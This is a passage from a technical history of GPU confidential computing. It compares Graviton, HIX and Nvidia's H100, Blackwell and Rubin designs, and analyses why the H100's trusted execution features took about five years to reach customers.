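The H100 proves its identity and encrypts its traffic much as Graviton does, but it trusts the GPU driver, as HIX does. Unlike either design, it gives the whole GPU to one customer at a time.

| | Graviton (2018) | HIX (2019) | H100 in CC mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | In the host's operating system, untrusted | In an enclave on the CPU, trusted | In the customer's CVM, trusted |
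| What the design isolates | A secure context, with many on one GPU | The GPU from the host, and each user's context from the others | A whole GPU, assigned to one CVM |
| Hardware changes | The GPU's command processor and PCIe controller, plus a built-in key | The CPU's instructions, page table walker and PCIe root complex | The GPU's firewalls, register filter, copy engines and root of trust |
| Encryption of data | In the CPU enclave and in kernels on the GPU's cores | In the CPU enclave and in kernels on the GPU's cores | In software in the CVM and in the GPU's copy engines |
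| Encryption of commands to the GPU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proof of the GPU's identity | Signature from a key fixed at manufacture | None from the GPU, only checks of its BIOS and PCIe route | Signature from a key fixed at manufacture |
| Physical attacks covered | Taps on the PCIe bus and the CPU's memory bus | None | Basic ones, such as taps on the same two buses |

Fournet listed Graviton and HIX as earlier work in his 2024 talk on the H100, but he did not trace any particular feature to either.

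### What Nvidia kept

All three designs leave data unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Graviton's argument for trusting that memory depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both early prototypes ran on gaming cards with separate memory chips, so the H100 is the first of the three to have HBM.

Like Graviton, the H100 has a secret key fixed at manufacture, but its signed report covers far more of the GPU's firmware and settings.

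Nvidia also followed Graviton in encrypting commands as well as copies. HIX could leave commands unencrypted because it assumed that nobody would tap the bus, but Nvidia's threat model includes such taps.

### The driver moves into the virtual machine

Graviton's command processor checks who owns each page because the attacker controls the driver that requests changes to the page tables. On the H100, the driver runs in the customer's confidential VM, and firewalls keep the host out of protected GPU memory. The host cannot map a victim's page into a second context, so Nvidia did not need Graviton's page-ownership table or the commands that maintain it.

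Trusting the driver also restored on-demand paging, which Graviton lacked. The H100's driver holds the encryption keys, so it can move pages in and out of the GPU. A program can therefore use more memory than the card has, though it runs slowly.

The H100's disadvantage is a larger trusted computing base (TCB). Graviton's users have to trust their application and the GPU runtime, while H100 users also have to trust a guest operating system and Nvidia's large GPU driver. On Azure, the confidential VM (CVM) also contains a small Microsoft hypervisor that manages memory encryption and provides the virtual security chip.

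A driver bug has different consequences in each design. Graviton's driver can stop a computation but should not be able to expose its data. HIX's driver controls every customer's context, so one bug could expose several customers' data. Each H100 customer runs a separate copy of the driver, which limits the damage to that customer. But the host can still alter messages in shared memory, and a bug in how the driver reads them could let the host compromise the driver.

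### Microsoft's reasons: compatibility and one driver

According to Fournet, the driver and the CUDA libraries are in a CVM so that customers can run unmodified CUDA applications and CC mode can use the same driver codebase as ordinary GPUs.

The early designs met neither requirement well. Wang and Oswald note that most research prototypes extended CPU TEEs, especially those that protect a process, such as Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone. SGX requires applications to be split, which works against the first requirement. Graviton and HIX work against the second because both need changes to the driver. Graviton's driver must request every page table change from the command processor, and HIX splits the driver between an enclave and the operating system. Nvidia would probably have had to maintain a separate version of its driver for either design.

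Later tests on CPUs support the choice of a virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 under both SGX and TDX and found TDX considerably easier to use. For SGX, they needed Gramine, a small library that replaces the operating system, and a file listing the enclave's size and trusted files. The same software ran in ordinary Ubuntu under TDX, though users had to set up disk encryption themselves.

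On one processor, the TDX virtual machine was a little slower than the SGX enclave. Compared with an unprotected machine, SGX had an overhead of 4.8 to 6.2% and TDX had an overhead of 5.5 to 10.7%, of which ordinary virtualisation accounted for 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points. Across two processors, TDX's overhead was 12 to 24%, while SGX's rose to as much as 230%, mainly because SGX treated the processors' separate memories as a single pool and could put all the data next to one processor. These results are for models running on CPUs, but they show how poorly enclaves can suit large machine learning programs.

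Even with one codebase, the operating system and driver needed changes. Azure divides a CVM's addresses into encrypted pages and shared pages, and devices can access only the shared ones. A driver that requests DMA buffers through Linux's standard functions needs no changes, but one that maps the buffers in other ways has to mark them as unencrypted. Microsoft's changes went into Linux 6.3, and a version for Ubuntu 22.04 followed. The hypervisor also has to pass on the GPU's signal that a copy has finished.

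Microsoft added two requirements in 2022. The protection should not make the GPU generate more heat than its cooling was designed to handle, and Azure's host had to keep enough control to administer the GPU. Graviton met the second requirement by leaving the driver with the host. The H100 meets it by letting the host reset the GPU and use a small set of registers.

### One customer per GPU

Graviton lets users who distrust each other run programs on one GPU at the same time. Nvidia assigns the whole GPU to one CVM, and only the driver in that CVM can use it.

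Trusting the driver makes it harder for customers to share an H100, because two customers cannot safely depend on a driver that one of them controls. They would need either ownership checks like Graviton's or separately protected hardware partitions. Multi-Instance GPU, which partitions the H100's hardware, does not work in CC mode.

Assigning a whole GPU to one CVM gives better protection against other customers. In his group's work on CPUs, Fournet distinguishes spatial isolation, which means that other virtual machines cannot observe or alter the state of the hardware in use, from temporal isolation, which means that one virtual machine leaves nothing behind for the next to observe. Having the whole GPU gives the CVM spatial isolation from other customers' programs on it, and the reset between customers is meant to provide temporal isolation. Graviton's threat model excluded leaks between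 users.

Small jobs can cost more on a confidential H100 than on a CPU with TDX because they cannot use all of the GPU's hardware. When Chrapek and colleagues ran the smallest Llama 2 model, the H100 cost up to twice as much per token. The CPU's price advantage shrank as batches grew and disappeared at 128 requests per batch.

### Encryption moves into the copy engines

Nvidia replaced the early designs' decryption kernels with AES-GCM hardware in the copy engines. This leaves the GPU's cores free and removes the need to load and check a decryption kernel.

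The difference in speed is large. Graviton took 177 milliseconds to send 64 MB, including 88 for decryption on the GPU. At Nvidia's early H100 figure of 4 GB/s, the same transfer takes

64 MB ÷ 4,000 MB/s = 16 milliseconds.

Some of this improvement comes from newer processors and some from the choice of cipher. AES-GCM both encrypts and authenticates data, so it doesn't need the separate SHA-3 hash that Graviton used alongside AES.

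Hardware encryption also strengthens the isolation. Under Graviton, results leave the GPU encrypted only if the user's software launches an encryption kernel first. The H100's copy engines encrypt whatever they write outside the protected region, so a mistaken command cannot make them send out readable data. The drawback is that changing the cipher now requires new hardware, which it did not under Graviton.

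### What Nvidia postponed

The H100 lacks the hardware encryption for NVLink that Microsoft had wanted, and its eight-GPU Protected PCIe mode leaves those links unencrypted. Customers can instead connect several CVMs with one GPU each, but the GPUs must then exchange data through their CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 GB/s for this route, compared with 40 GB/s without confidential computing. That would badly slow a model split across GPUs, because its parts exchange data constantly.

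Nvidia also postponed direct transfers between the GPU and a CVM's private memory. The CPU blocks these transfers because a CVM has no reason to trust a device that the host attached, so the H100 must use bounce buffers. Removing the buffers depends on two standards from PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe.

### PCIe IDE and TDISP

PCI-SIG published Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) in 2020 as an addition to PCIe 5.0 and included it in PCIe 6.0 in January 2022. IDE encrypts the data in each PCIe packet with AES-GCM and detects packets that someone has altered, replayed or reordered. The hardware at each end encrypts and decrypts the data, so the driver no longer has to encrypt it before sending it. Packets can stay encrypted as they cross a switch if the switch supports this. Their headers normally stay readable, because a switch needs the address to route them.

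IDE protects the connection but does not determine which devices may read a CVM's memory. The **TEE Device Interface Security Protocol** (TDISP), which PCI-SIG published in 2022, handles that decision. It works as follows:

1. The host configures the GPU and assigns it to a CVM. At this point the GPU's interface is unlocked.
2. A trusted component of the CPU platform asks the GPU to lock the interface. The GPU records the settings that matter for security, including its address ranges, and enters the locked state.
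3. The CVM checks the GPU's certificates and measurements, along with a report of the locked settings.
4. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the interface enters the run state. The CPU then lets the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory by DMA.
5. If the host later changes a locked setting, the interface enters an error state. It stops handling confidential data until the CVM repeats the process.

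When a program copies a matrix to a GPU this way, the GPU reads it directly from private memory. The CPU's PCIe hardware encrypts the matrix on the way out and the GPU's hardware decrypts it on arrival, so the driver does not have to encrypt it or copy it to shared memory.

TDISP's locked state addresses an attack that HIX's MMIO lockdown was also built to stop, in which the host changes a device's addresses after a CVM or enclave has begun to trust it. The two mechanisms respond differently:

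| | HIX's MMIO lockdown | TDISP with IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Where enforcement happens | The CPU's root complex | The device |
| If the host changes a protected setting | The root complex discards the change | The device enters an error state and stops |
| Switches along the route | Lockdown freezes their routing | Encryption protects the packets |
| Evidence for the user | The CPU measures the route | The device signs its measurements and reports its settings |
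| Ending the protection | The enclave returns the GPU, or the machine restarts | The CVM stops the interface, and the device clears its secrets |

HIX has to freeze the routing because its commands cross the bus unencrypted. IDE encrypts packets, so a host that redirects one cannot read it. TDISP also protects against physical taps on the bus, but it requires support from both the CPU and the GPU, whereas HIX works with an unmodified GPU.

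The resemblance does not show that HIX influenced the standard, because any design that checks a device's settings once has to prevent or detect later changes. TDISP came too late to shape the H100, which Nvidia announced in March 2022.

### What Blackwell added

Nvidia describes Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, as the first GPU capable of TEE-I/O, its name for direct transfers using TDISP and IDE. Blackwell also has encryption hardware for NVLink, which works at nearly the full speed of the link, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

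Customers could not use either feature at first. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink serve one CVM. But according to Nvidia's release notes from the same month, a CVM could use only one B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, and still needed a bounce buffer, and automatic key replacement did not work on Blackwell. A month earlier, Gu and colleagues had observed that Nvidia was gradually adding software support for confidential computing.

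**NVLink encryption** arrived with later software. A customer on the forum reported that NVLink did not appear in a CVM with eight GPUs, and Nvidia promised support in a coming release. The customer later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. In July 2026, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed support for up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink on both the B200 and the newer B300. Blackwell therefore met the NVLink requirement Microsoft set out in 2022.

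**Direct transfers** have taken longer. The August 2025 white paper describes TDISP and IDE as an alternative to bounce buffers in one passage and as a future option in another. In July 2026, Nvidia still listed reduced bandwidth from the CPU to the GPU as one of the two main causes of slowdowns on Blackwell. Gu and colleagues' 2026 paper says that driver 590 sends all data through the bounce buffer. The hardware may support direct transfers, but there is no good evidence that customers could use them as of December 2026.

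Software has since reduced the overhead. Nvidia tested Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on B300s with between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, CC mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached that level.

These losses are smaller than those Yin and Wang had measured on Blackwell two months earlier. The tests are not directly comparable, but Nvidia used software with several changes for CC mode:

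- FlashInfer, a library that picks the fastest version of each kernel, now reads the GPU's own clock, because CC mode makes the usual timers inaccurate.
- SGLang, a program that serves language models, copies finished tokens to the CPU in a separate worker, so that the next step does not have to wait.
- SGLang also replays recorded groups of kernel launches, which reduces the overhead of launching each one.

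These changes work around slow launches and copies but don't make the encrypted connection faster. A program that moves a lot of data between the CPU and the GPU will gain less from them than a chatbot will.

### Does Blackwell encrypt its HBM?

Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, introduces encryption for both HBM and NVLink. They had not tested this, because no cloud provider then offered a B100 in CC mode.

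They were right that Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic but probably wrong that it encrypts HBM. The August 2025 white paper describes encrypted NVLink and direct transfers on Blackwell but does not mention encrypted HBM. Nvidia's release notes from that month mention encrypted memory traffic only for the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, which has separate memory chips, and not for the B200, which uses HBM. *CloakLM* also contradicts the claim about HBM.

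Nvidia appears to encrypt memory only where an attacker could easily reach the connection, so the B200 and B300 still depend on the GPU package to protect their memory. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to make Blackwell noticeably slower than the H100 in CC mode, but that part of their forecast does not apply if HBM remains unencrypted.

### Rubin and the options in December 2026

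Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia announced it at the 2026 CES trade show as a system that encrypts every bus between these processors. Nvidia describes the rack as a single security domain.

The rack uses NVLink-C2C, Nvidia's direct link between a CPU and a GPU. This could avoid the slow encrypted transfers over PCIe that limit Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia says performance is close to normal, but its July 2026 benchmark covers only Blackwell.

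Nvidia also offers "confidential bare metal", in which a customer such as an AI company controls a dedicated machine instead of renting a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The customer verifies the machine and doesn't have to trust the infrastructure provider. This suits a company that wants to run its model in someone else's data centre without revealing the weights.

Nvidia's documents support the following picture for December 2026:

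| GPU | GPUs protected together | Links between GPUs | GPU memory | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | One, or eight in Protected PCIe mode | Unencrypted | Unencrypted HBM | Validated for confidential containers |
| B200 | One to eight | Encrypted | HBM, probably unencrypted | Validated for confidential containers |
| B300 | Up to eight | Encrypted | HBM, probably unencrypted | Supported and tested by Nvidia, but not on the container list |
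| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | One | Not applicable | Encrypted traffic to separate memory chips | Validated for confidential containers |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | "Protected", with no mention of encryption | Described as supported, but not on the container list |

The container list comes from Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which covers software packages that run inside CVMs. That document also requires all the GPUs on a server to belong to one CVM. But since August 2025, Nvidia's ordinary CVM software has supported several CVMs on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU.

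Rubin's availability is the least certain. Nvidia says on its product page that Rubin supports confidential computing and refers readers to a list of supported platforms for details, but the container list at the end of November 2026 included only Hopper and Blackwell. The only customer example on the product page that names a GPU generation is a project by Dell and SpaceXAI, which uses Blackwell. Some customers may still be able to use confidential computing on Rubin, since the container list covers only one kind of software. But Hopper and Blackwell are the better choices for a customer who needs a documented and validated configuration in December 2026.

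## Why the product took about five years

The five years run from October 2018, when Volos and colleagues presented Graviton, to July 2023, when customers could first try confidential computing on an H100. Other end points give anything from three and a half to six years:

| Date | Event | Months after Graviton |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Researchers present Graviton | 0 |
| April 2019 | Other groups present HIX and HETEE | 6 |
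| May 2020 | Nvidia launches the A100 | 19 |
| March 2021 | AMD launches processors with SEV-SNP | 29 |
| September 2021 | Nvidia applies for a patent on a TEE that spans several GPUs | 35 |
| March 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100, and Microsoft announces its A100 preview | 41 |
| July 2023 | Nvidia opens early access on the H100 | 57 |
| November 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of H100s on Azure | 61 |
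| February 2024 | Nvidia dates the release notes for the general version | 64 |
| April 2024 | Nvidia announces general availability | 66 |
| September 2024 | Microsoft makes confidential H100s generally available on Azure | 71 |

Nvidia (2022) announced the H100 on 22 March 2022, and early access to its trusted execution features followed 16 months later. Their general release has two possible dates. Nvidia (2024) called them "formally released" in notes from February 2024, but the post index on Nvidia's *H100* page dates the public announcement to 25 April.

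Customers who rented their GPUs waited longer. Hande's *General Availability* (2024) announced the Azure version on 24 September 2024, after a ten-month preview. Azure was the first cloud provider to offer confidential computing on H100s, according to Su's *NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Microsoft Azure Confidential Virtual Machines*.

Nvidia worked on Graviton's idea for only part of this time. Its collaboration with Microsoft began in 2020, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia worked on a GPU TEE before then.

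### Only a manufacturer could build it

Researchers could design a GPU TEE but could not build one into Nvidia's hardware. Because Nvidia's GPUs are proprietary, Graviton's designers had to emulate their changes. Gu and colleagues call the "immutability of commodity GPUs" one of the greatest challenges in the field, and add that researchers have generally had more freedom to customise other accelerators, such as Graphcore's.

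This explains why no university released a working version of Graviton, but not Nvidia's delay, since Nvidia could change its own chips and firmware.

Intel also had a design for protecting GPU memory that belongs to TDX virtual machines, described in a patent application published in 2020. Prosecution Insights' *Confidential Computing Using Multi-Instancing of Parallel Processors* reproduces the rejection in which a US patent examiner cited Intel's application against an Nvidia application on dividing a GPU among TEEs. In Intel's design, a trusted controller on the GPU keeps a table with an entry for each allocated page of memory. The ordinary driver still manages the memory, but the controller checks that no page already belongs to someone else. This closely resembles Graviton's page-ownership table.

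By 2020, at least two large chipmakers had the basic idea of GPU trusted execution or were starting to work on it. Nvidia still describes the H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing, so having an early design did not guarantee a quick release.

### The chip calendar

Large GPUs take years to design. *Get Inside Look at the Journey to NVIDIA Ampere GPUs* (Finkle, 2020) reports that Jonah Alben, one of the two leaders of Nvidia's GPU engineering, had spent four years on the A100 when Nvidia launched it in May 2020. He therefore began work on it around 2016, more than two years before Graviton. If the H100 also took four years, Nvidia started it in early 2018, still before Graviton.

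Space on the A100 was tight too. The chip had 54 billion transistors, and Alben's team had to keep it within the largest area the manufacturing equipment could print. Security circuits need little room (less than 1% of the chip in Graphcore's case), but they would have competed for space with features Nvidia had already planned.

Nvidia's engineers say that they requested the circuits for confidential computing late in the H100's hardware development, and that the company's teams found a way to add them. They do not give a date, but patent filings and a leak narrow the possible dates.

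The latest possible date is tape-out, when a company sends the finished design to the factory. *nVidia "Hopper" Tape-Out* (Leonidas, 2021) preserves a tweet from 20 July 2021 saying that the H100's generation would tape out soon. Notebookcheck took this to mean autumn 2021. The leak is weak evidence, because its author deleted the tweet and Notebookcheck's article also predicted two connected chips, whereas the H100 has one. But a tape-out in the second half of 2021 is consistent with the H100's announcement in March 2022.

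The patent application *Implementing trusted executing environments across multiple processor devices* (Rogers, Overby and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU with a secure mode, a protected memory region and a key for data that travels between accelerators. Nvidia filed it on 24 September 2021, so its engineers had worked out the main parts of the design by then.

The earliest date for the request is less certain. Nvidia's engineers describe the H100 features as the next step after their A100 version, which they developed with Microsoft. That would put the request between 2020 and the middle of 2021.

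Nvidia filed a more detailed patent application on 21 March 2022, the day before it announced the H100. *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023) covers the firewalls, the compute protected region and the copy engines that encrypt data. The filing date is weak evidence of when the engineers finished the design. In many countries a company can lose patent rights by announcing an invention before filing, so Nvidia had a reason to file before the announcement.

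### Why a late request could succeed

Late changes to a chip are expensive because engineers have to test the whole design again. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia leans on AI pretty hard*, an Nvidia speaker calls design verification the "real long pole", or longest step, in the work before tape-out.

The changes for confidential computing were probably small enough to fit into the H100's development. The firewalls, the register filter and the encryption circuits sit mainly where data enters or leaves the GPU, so Nvidia did not have to redesign the cores. It could also reuse the A100's rule about writing outside a protected region.

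An earlier request would probably not have produced an earlier chip. When Volos and colleagues presented Graviton, the A100 was only 19 months from launch, and its tape-out must have come well before the launch. Nvidia would have had to adopt the idea almost immediately to include new circuits in the A100. The H100 was the next data-centre generation, so March 2022 was close to the earliest realistic date for announcing a GPU with full protection.

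A request that came too late for the H100 would have delayed the product by about two years, because Nvidia launched the two generations 22 months apart.

The late request may also explain why the H100 has no encryption hardware in its NVLink connections. Microsoft had asked for it, and Nvidia was already working on protection across several GPUs in September 2021, but there may not have been time to redesign the links. Nvidia has not given a reason, so this is only a guess.

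A later start on the circuits also meant a later start on the software. The speaker in PC Gamer says Nvidia has an executable model of a GPU before tape-out. Programmers could presumably use it to begin work before the chip exists, but only once the model includes the new features.

### Customer demand

Nvidia has not explained why its engineers asked so late. One possibility is that few customers wanted a confidential GPU in 2018 and 2019.

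The engineers' account gives this some support. They say the work began when a few people at Nvidia wondered whether film protection could also guard computation. That sounds more like an engineers' idea than a response to customers' orders. Microsoft was the exception. Its researchers had been proposing confidential GPUs since Graviton, and its cloud business bought GPUs in large numbers.

Most of the evidence of demand comes from later. Bosch's interest appears in Microsoft's post from March 2022. Hande quotes several organisations that had tried or planned to use confidential H100s on Azure:

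- OpenAI had tested the service with Whisper, its model for transcribing speech.
- The software company ServiceNow was using it through another company's platform.
- The network company F5 saw a use for it in training models on private data.
- The bank RBC wanted to protect customer data during training and inference.

Other customers had experimented with video surveillance, car designs and the joint analysis of billions of financial transactions. Microsoft chose these examples for a launch announcement, and they show that the product had uses but not what customers wanted in 2018. RBC says it had worked with Microsoft on confidential computing since the technology's early days on Azure. In those years Azure offered it only on CPUs.

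The boom in generative AI came too late to influence the H100's hardware. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after Nvidia announced the chip. The boom may have encouraged Nvidia and Microsoft to finish the software. In March 2023, Delignat-Lavaud listed private chatbot conversations as one of four uses for confidential GPUs.

Nvidia attributes the general release to the "overwhelming success" of early access but does not say how many customers took part. Weak early demand is a plausible cause of the late request, but there is little direct evidence for or against it.

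### Waiting for the CPU

The H100 depends on a confidential virtual machine, so Nvidia needed processors that could run one. AMD's SEV-SNP arrived with the EPYC 7003 series, which AMD said was available immediately. *AMD Unveils New Security Features With Launch of EPYC 7003 Series Processors* (Vumetric, 2021) dates the launch to 15 March 2021. That was a year before Nvidia announced the H100 and 28 months before early access, so AMD's hardware did not delay the product.

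The wait for a suitable CPU could have delayed an earlier product. If Nvidia had built full protection into the A100, the GPU would have launched ten months before a suitable AMD processor. Graviton avoided this dependency by using an SGX enclave, since Intel already sold processors with SGX. Nvidia preferred to run unmodified programs in a virtual machine, so it depended more on the CPU schedule.

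Intel came later, launching Sapphire Rapids, its first server processors with TDX, in January 2023. That July, Nvidia still described TDX on those processors as an early-access feature for select customers. When Nvidia announced general availability in April 2024, the only Intel processors on its list were Emerald Rapids, which Intel had launched four months earlier. Customers with Intel servers had to wait for the CPU, but Nvidia was able to begin with AMD.

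Operating system support took longer to arrive than the processors. The example configuration for early access used a pre-release version of Linux 5.19 and an experimental branch of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine. The general release still needed a vendor fork of Linux, a modified version that a company maintains separately from the official one.

In April 2024, Nvidia expected the official Linux 6.9 to work for both the host and the virtual machine. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* later required 6.11 or newer for AMD hosts and a vendor fork of 6.12 for Intel hosts. Official Linux support therefore came after the product.

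The H100 shipped without TDISP, so unfinished device standards did not block it. Intel announced TDX Connect, its support for trusted devices, only in 2023, according to insideHPC's *Intel, NVIDIA to Collaborate on Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (2023). Nvidia endorsed TDX Connect but released the H100 with driver encryption and bounce buffers instead of waiting for it.

### A root of trust built over four generations

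Attestation needs a GPU that can prove which firmware it is running. Nvidia added the necessary parts gradually, as its 2023 post and Nertney describe:

| Generation | Year | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Volta (V100) | 2017 | The GPU checks that nobody has altered its start-up firmware |
| Turing (T4) | 2018 | Encrypted firmware, which is harder to search for flaws |
| Ampere (A100) | 2020 | An external microcontroller that checks whether firmware is still valid, so Nvidia can revoke old versions |
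| Hopper (H100) | 2022 | A root of trust on the chip, and measured boot |

Nertney named this sequence "The Road to Confidential Computing" after the H100 was finished, so the name may not reflect an earlier plan. The V100's protection came before Graviton. All of these features also make it harder to install malicious firmware, which is useful on an ordinary GPU, and Nvidia may have added the earlier ones for that reason alone.

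The H100 clearly benefited from this work, but Nvidia may not have had to wait for it. Graphcore put the root of trust for its experimental processor in a separate microcontroller on the board, so it did not have to change the main chip to add one. This left an exposed connection that an attacker could tap. Nvidia could have made a similar compromise on the A100 if it had wanted a product sooner, though the A100 would still have lacked encryption circuits in its copy engines.

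### Sixteen months from announcement to early access

After announcing the H100, Nvidia still had work to do before customers could use it as a confidential GPU. The company lists this work as new secure firmware and microcode, new paths through the CUDA driver, and procedures for verifying attestation reports.

GPU trusted execution also needed support from the rest of the server. For early access, Nvidia specified minimum versions of the start-up firmware on servers from Supermicro and ASRock Rack, and told customers of other manufacturers to ask which version they needed. Microsoft had to change its hypervisor and contribute code to Linux before Azure could attach a GPU to a CVM.

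Attestation services were still incomplete in July 2023. Nvidia could verify a GPU's report, and Intel was developing a service called Project Amber to verify its CPUs. insideHPC quotes Intel as saying that Project Amber would integrate with Nvidia's service, so customers could not yet check both processors in one place.

Nvidia does not say how long each task took or which one finished last, but software is the best-supported explanation for these 16 months because the list of tasks is long.

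### From early access to general release

Nvidia treated early access as a test. Nertney warned that the software might not support everything described in his white paper, and recommended using only "representative data and code" until the general release, so a hospital trying the system was supposed to use invented patient records rather than real ones.

Before the general release, Nvidia's engineers wanted to finish optimising performance and to have the software in use long enough for any security problems to appear. The April 2024 announcement lists performance improvements and a hardened driver as the main changes, which matches those conditions. Nvidia has not published what problems it found or how much faster the software became.

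| | Early access, July 2023 | General release, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA version | 12.2 Update 1 | 12.4 |
| Nvidia driver | 535.86 | 550.54.15 |
| AMD processors | Milan and Genoa | Milan and Genoa |
| Intel processors | Sapphire Rapids, for select customers | Emerald Rapids |
| Hypervisors | KVM | KVM and Azure's Hyper-V |
| Nvidia's advice | Use representative data and code only | Attest the GPU regularly |

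Nvidia released the product before all its features were ready. In July 2023, Nertney wrote that the software replaced encryption keys automatically, but the release notes from February 2024 list this feature as missing. Customers had to restart the CVM to get new keys.

The notes list other limits that suggest unfinished work. Customers could assign only one GPU to each CVM, and Nvidia warned that assigning more would have unpredictable results. CUDA could keep no more than 18 contexts open at once because secure channels to the copy engines were limited. Developers could profile programs but not debug them. These gaps indicate that Nvidia released the product when the basic system was stable and fast enough, rather than waiting to finish every feature it had originally planned.

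Azure took another five months. Hande's announcement covers virtual machines in two regions, each with one H100, 40 virtual CPUs and 320 GB of memory. Microsoft has not explained why its preview lasted ten months.

### Graphcore and the A100 as comparisons

Two other projects help to separate the time needed for circuits from the time needed for everything else.

Graphcore's TEE circuits were probably finished by mid-2020, about 21 months after Graviton. Nearly two years later, the feature still needed significant work, and it apparently never reached customers.

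The circuits were therefore not the slow part at Graphcore. But its processor was easier to protect than a GPU, and two of Graviton's designers were on the team. Graphcore also had less money than Nvidia and fewer customers to justify the remaining work, so the feature may have stalled for commercial reasons.

Software and cloud integration took time even without new circuits. Nvidia changed only the firmware on the A100, but the private preview came 22 months after the GPU's launch. Nvidia and Microsoft did not spend all of that time working on it. The preview lacked a confidential virtual machine on the CPU side, and Microsoft never made it generally available.

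The A100 also shows why Nvidia had to work within its chip release schedule, since full protection needed circuits that only a new generation could provide. The delay came from waiting for that generation, though designing the circuits themselves may have taken little effort compared with the rest of the chip.

### Weighing the causes

| Proposed cause | Basis | Delay it could explain |
|---|---|---|
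| Outsiders could not change Nvidia's GPUs | Documented | Why researchers stopped at prototypes, but not Nvidia's own delay |
| Chip calendar | Launch dates documented, effect inferred | Most of the 41 months before the announcement |
| Late request for the circuits | Documented by Nvidia, effect inferred | Probably none before the announcement, perhaps part of the 16 months after it |
| Weak early demand | Inferred | Perhaps the lack of visible work at Nvidia before 2020 |
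| CPU support | Documented | None on AMD, but up to December 2023 for full support on Intel |
| Root of trust | Growth documented, effect inferred | Unclear, and it overlaps with the chip calendar |
| Firmware, drivers, attestation and Linux | Tasks documented, their individual lengths unknown | Most of the 16 months before early access |
| Performance work and security testing | Documented by Nvidia | Most of the seven to nine months before general release |
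| Unfinished device standards | Ruled out by the H100's release without TDISP | None |

Nvidia's chip release schedule and the software work account for most of the five years. The software work is better documented, because Nvidia listed it and customers could see the results arrive in stages. The explanation based on the schedule assumes that the A100 was already too far along to change in late 2018. If Nvidia could have added circuits to the A100 as late in its development as it did with the H100, weak demand or low priority inside the company explains more of the first 41 months.
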